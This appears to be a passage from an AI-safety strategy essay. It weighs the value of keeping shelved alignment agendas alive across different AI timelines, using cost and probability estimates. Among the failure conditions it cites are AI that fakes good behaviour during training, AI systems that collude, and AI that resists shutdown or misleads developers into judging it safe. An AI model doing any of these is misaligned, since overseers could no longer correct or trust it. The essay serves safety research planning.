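If an agenda is testable now, saving two years is more than twice as valuable with a three-year median timeline as with a ten-year one. Someone with a ten-year median would probably have finished in time anyway, while someone with a three-year median may have no time to spare. If the agenda can't be tested for another eight years, the saving is less valuable with the three-year median, because someone with that timeline probably doesn't have eight years. The gain is the same under both medians when the wait is about five and a half years.

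Very short timelines also reduce the value of this insurance. If the agenda is testable now, the gain peaks at 38 points when the median timeline is about 15 months. It drops to 23 points when the median is six months, because even a restart that takes one year then usually finishes too late.

$W$ can also be the number of years before people discover that the favoured approach has failed. In this model, if there is still time left after $W$ years, the odds are the same as at the start, so a faster restart is again worth 29 or 12 points.

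Real forecasts don't quite fit this formula. The philosopher Toby Ord collected several in *Broad timelines* (2026), and all of them have long tails. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was four years away, but he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. With the same median, the formula gives only 1.3%. Kokotajlo has since shortened his forecasts, but the long tail matters more here than the exact date, because it means the formula undervalues agendas with long waits, especially for people whose medians are short.

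### Whether anyone will need it

A faster restart is worth nothing if the favoured approaches succeed, or if the old agenda doesn't work either. The full insurance value is

$$V = p_n\, p_w\, G\, B - C$$

where $p_n$ is the chance that the favoured approaches fail and people notice in time to act, $p_w$ is the chance that the revived agenda then works, $B$ is the benefit if it does, and $C$ is the cost of upkeep.

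If $p_n$ is 30% and $p_w$ is 10%, both invented numbers, maintaining an agenda that is testable now raises the chance of a rescue by about 0.9 percentage points with a three-year median and 0.4 with a ten-year median. With an eight-year wait, the gains are 0.14 and 0.21 points. Even a gain of 0.1 points may be worth a few salaries if the alternative is losing control of AI, but other safety work competes for the same people and has to be judged the same way.

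Short timelines also lower the expected cost of upkeep, because the payments stop if time runs out. Over an eight-year wait, someone with a three-year median expects to pay for about 3.6 years, and someone with a ten-year median for about 6.1. Each year of upkeep yields 1.3 points of $G$ for the first person and 1.1 for the second. An agenda with a long wait is therefore about equally good value for both, although its total benefit is smaller with the shorter median.

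A shelved agenda is useful as a backup only if people notice that the main approach has failed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes the risk that AI-run research wrongly persuades developers that a dangerous system is safe. In that case they would have no reason to turn to a backup, however well maintained. The agenda could still help if researchers used it before the failure, as a second check on the main approach.

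### A backup that fails for different reasons

The chance $p_w$ applies only to cases in which the favoured approach has already failed. A method that works 90% of the time is useless as a backup if the other 10% are exactly the cases in which the favoured approach fails. The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) similarly argued that a research direction is worthwhile if it covers reasonable assumptions that other work leaves out. One neglected assumption at the time was that general AI would consist of many separate modules, while MIRI's work mostly assumed a single unified agent.

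*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten methods fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, this happens 10% of the time, and ten methods are no better than one.

They then judged how seven alignment methods would cope with seven conditions that might arise. Three of the methods come from agendas covered here, and the table compares those three with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard tuning method.

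| Condition | Human feedback | Debate | Amplification | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept extra cost or weaker performance | copes | unclear | fails | fails |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | fails | fails | copes | fails |
| AI learns early in training to fake good behaviour | fails | copes | may fail | copes |
| AI systems collude | copes | fails | may fail | unclear |
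| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | fails | fails | copes | copes |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | fails | fails | copes | copes |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | fails | fails | fails | copes |

Human feedback fails under five of these conditions. Debate also fails under four of the five, amplification may fail under two, and Scientist AI fails under one. If each of the five were equally likely to be the one that caused human feedback to fail, $p_w$ could be at most 20% for debate, 60% for amplification and 80% for Scientist AI. The true values would be lower, because each method can also fail for other reasons.

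Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of the ratings depend on how the system is built. They expect amplification to avoid broad misbehaviour because it would teach a model its skills step by step, without first training it on a large amount of human text. Anyone reviving amplification now would almost certainly start from an existing language model, which would remove that advantage. The same applies to Scientist AI if its developers adapt an existing model to save time.

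A faster restart can therefore make a backup less independent. Suppose that starting from an existing model cuts the restart from three years to one but halves $p_w$ from 20% to 10%. With a three-year median, the chance of a working backup in time falls from 10% to 7.9%, so the slower route is better. With a one-year median, the chance rises from 2.5% to 5%, so the faster route is better.

The case for debate is stronger than its overlap with human feedback suggests. Dung and Mai consider it the only affordable method on their list that isn't especially vulnerable to early deception, and they would pair it with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly. Together, the two methods cover nearly all seven conditions. Dung and Mai also favour keeping some methods "in reserve" in case circumstances change. Their example is Thornley's POST agents, which developers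 could use if resistance to shutdown became a serious problem.

The main approach and its backup can also fail together if the same researchers work on both. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that AI agents with the same weights and training data tend to make related mistakes. If one model does all the research, a single blind spot could ruin both approaches. Giving the backup to a different model, or to a few people who know the old agenda well, would make that less likely.

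### Which timelines to insure against

Someone unsure how much time is left also has to decide which possibilities to prepare for. Forethought's January 2026 research note, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, compares how much good a given effort would do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It sets aside how likely each scenario is.

According to the note, work on preventing an AI takeover has the most influence if timelines are two to ten years. People who can start useful research immediately have the most influence toward the short end of that range, when fewer others are working on the problem. Funders have more influence toward the long end, because new organisations need time before they can spend large sums well.

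The note also accounts for how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover. Its two authors separately estimated that such a future would be worth 29% and 54% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because very fast progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Work aimed at 2027 therefore has to reduce takeover risk by 29% to 54% more to be equally valuable.

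In the insurance model, an agenda that is testable now easily passes this test, since its gain is 2.4 times as large with a three-year median as with a ten-year median. An agenda with an eight-year wait fails, because its gain is a third smaller with the shorter median. Researchers who know an old agenda should therefore concentrate on what they can test now, while funders are better placed to support agendas that may have to wait. These conclusions are tentative, because the authors say they could easily have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

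In a 2026 post on the blog Multiplier, tlevin argues for weighting each period by how important its decisions are and how much influence a person has over them. tlevin starts from Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate that 15% of the important decisions about AI will come before 2029 and 40% after 2036, then counts influence before 2029 as three times as great as in 2029–2036, and influence after 2036 as a third as great. With these multipliers, the period before 2029 gets 44% of the total weight and the period after 2036 gets 13%. tlevin admits that the multipliers may be totally wrong, but the example shows how someone can expect most decisions to come later and still prefer to work on the near term.

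Greenblatt's estimate also affects what $T$ should mean. Greenblatt gives even odds of fully automated AI research by March 2031 but expects many important decisions after that. If people still control those decisions, an agenda revived after AI has taken over most research could be useful. For an agenda about keeping that control, $T$ would end earlier.

### Unfinished agendas as directions for AI

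So far, $W$ has been a fixed wait in the model. Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that AI could shorten it. People might need decades to finish agent foundations, but AIs might finish it quickly given a clear enough starting point. Even a "hopelessly incomplete" agenda could direct them towards a problem. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study.

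Under this argument, the wait ends when AI becomes good enough at research, and short timelines bring that date forward. Whether an agenda is ready in time depends on the gap between that date and the end of $T$. If AI could finish an agenda in three months, a six-month gap would be long enough and a one-month gap would be too short, whether the median timeline was three years or ten.

Nikola Jurkovic replied that someone must choose to pursue the agenda. If a company's leaders don't take it seriously, their AI agents are unlikely to work on it unless the agents can choose their own work or persuade the leaders. Researchers should therefore try to make an agenda credible and agree on how it would help. Jurkovic also suggested that they prepare to supervise AI agents and leave engineering-heavy projects until AI has made engineering easy.

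John Wentworth thought company leaders would matter much less, because no company had a lasting lead and outsiders could already direct models nearly as good as the best to work on their own agendas. Lucas Teixeira objected that companies could keep most of their computing power for internal research and leave outsiders behind. Wentworth answered that outsiders need only one company with a strong model to sell them access, and he doubted that alignment research would need so much computing power. Thane Ruthenis pointed out that companies might restrict access to dangerous models, and that a 90-day lead could become a huge gap if progress sped up enough.

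Evidence from 2026 supports parts of both positions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that people at AI companies still set the broad research directions, as Jurkovic assumed. But the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If that continues, agents will increasingly choose what to study, and an unfashionable agenda will need either a human advocate or a prominent place in what the agents read. The report also describes companies' internal agents as the real frontier, so outsiders may be working with weaker ones, though this matters less for an agenda that an older model can finish.

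The plan also requires people to judge the results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen et al., 2026) contrasts the failures it targets, which have public benchmarks, with hard-to-supervise problems such as overseeing AI more capable than its overseers. Debate and amplification address that last problem. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith expects people to find conceptual work harder to evaluate than experiments, because often they can evaluate it only by thinking about it. Carlsmith hopes that AI could first automate the experimental work, which would then help people test the systems that do the conceptual work.

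*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* adds that an AI's choices about which research directions to fund are also hard to check, because people may approve a poor allocation without seeing what is wrong. A written agenda gives them something to compare those choices with, though it may contain old mistakes.

Charbel-Raphaël objected to Vladimir_Nesov that flawed agendas could entrench bad ideas, and guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. Such research also takes time away from work on current models or policy. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected that theorists like the argument for long-horizon research because it justifies what they already do.

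In the insurance model, if the median timeline is three years, a project that needs ten more years of human work has a 10% chance of finishing in time, so a tenfold loss in value is about right. A project that needs only one year to restart has a 79% chance, so it loses about a fifth of its value. The objection is therefore strong against paying people to finish agent foundations by hand, but much weaker against paying them to leave it in a form that others can quickly pick up.

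### Four ways to keep an agenda

The cheapest option is to shelve an agenda completely and rely on its published papers. Alternatively, the people leaving it can write a proper record, one or two researchers can keep working on it, or a funder can support a whole group. The table shows what each option might achieve for an agenda that can be tested now. The restart times are assumptions.

| Option | Cost | Restart time | In time, median of 3 years | In time, median of 10 years |
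|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shelving | none | 3 years | 50% | 81% |
| Written record | about $75,000 once | 2 years | 63% | 87% |
| One or two researchers | $300,000–600,000 a year | 1 year | 79% | 93% |
| Active funding | $2.4 million a year or more | 6 months | 89% | 97% |

The record and researcher costs are based on 500 hours for the record and 2,000 for a year's work, at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues assumed for a researcher. The last cost is roughly what the Center for Human-Compatible AI received each year from its 2021 grant. Small theory projects, such as Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, can be much cheaper.

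An idea can survive even when its agenda is fully shelved, as when the MONA paper cited Christiano's essay a decade later. But papers are useful only if people find them, and Holtman's work on corrigibility went largely unnoticed. A group that keeps its results private, as MIRI mostly did after 2018, leaves others even less to recover.

A good record would include what published papers tend to omit, such as failed attempts, why work stopped, and the first experiment to run if a better model arrives. Barnes and Christiano's 2020 post on debate did much of this. It explained the problem of obfuscated arguments clearly enough for others to take it up in 2025, but five years is a slow restart. Data and code can also help, as they did in Heath's follow-up to MONA. But code goes out of date quickly and AI can increasingly rewrite it, so a short record should prioritize the reasoning.

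Some of what researchers learn by working on an agenda is hard to write down. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI is rapidly taking over well-specified technical work, while people still have to turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which ones matter. In March, Africa expected AI to make this work perhaps twice as productive, with no larger change within 18 months. Debate research at Google DeepMind had gone slowly even with a strong team and access to automation. The team ran into problems it hadn't foreseen, such as juries whose members were too strongly correlated. A researcher who had worked through such problems could steer a team of agents away from them and, as Jurkovic recommends, argue for the agenda inside a company.

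The cases offer some support for keeping people. Some of the original proposers helped write both the 2025 debate paper on obfuscated arguments and the AssistanceZero paper. But assistance games took almost nine years to reach that point, even though their inventors were available throughout. No two agendas differ only in how people preserved them, so the cases can't show that keeping one or two researchers would cut a restart from three years to one. An agenda that depends on one person is also easy to lose, as corrigibility could be if Thornley left.

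Active funding gives an agenda the best chance, but the assumed six-month restart looks optimistic for anything that needs a new kind of AI system. LawZero has money and staff but still has no working Scientist AI that others can use. Active programmes may also be hard to end. *When is AI safety research harmful* considers the argument that people should continue research of uncertain value because stopping a programme is easier than starting one. A reader replied that stopping is often harder than starting once people are paid to do the work, particularly if outsiders can't easily judge it.

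With a three-year median, the record adds 13 points for a single payment of $75,000. One or two researchers add another 16 points for at least $300,000 a year, and active funding adds 10 more for about $2 million a year on top of that. The record is therefore the obvious thing to fund first, even if it saves only a few months rather than the assumed year. Researchers on a small agenda should write one before the last of them leaves, because reconstructing the reasoning later would take longer and might not be possible.

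Four agendas have not clearly returned. One of them, agent foundations, already has a handful of researchers. Putting two people on each of the other three (amplification, impact measures and quantilizers) would cost up to $1.8 million a year. Those six people would be about 1% of the more than 500 full-time equivalents that Arb Research estimated for the standard tuning methods, so moving them would hardly slow the main approach. Moving them could still be a real loss if they were unusually good at something else. Researchers can test parts of all three agendas now, which makes them better candidates under short timelines than their long dormancy suggests.
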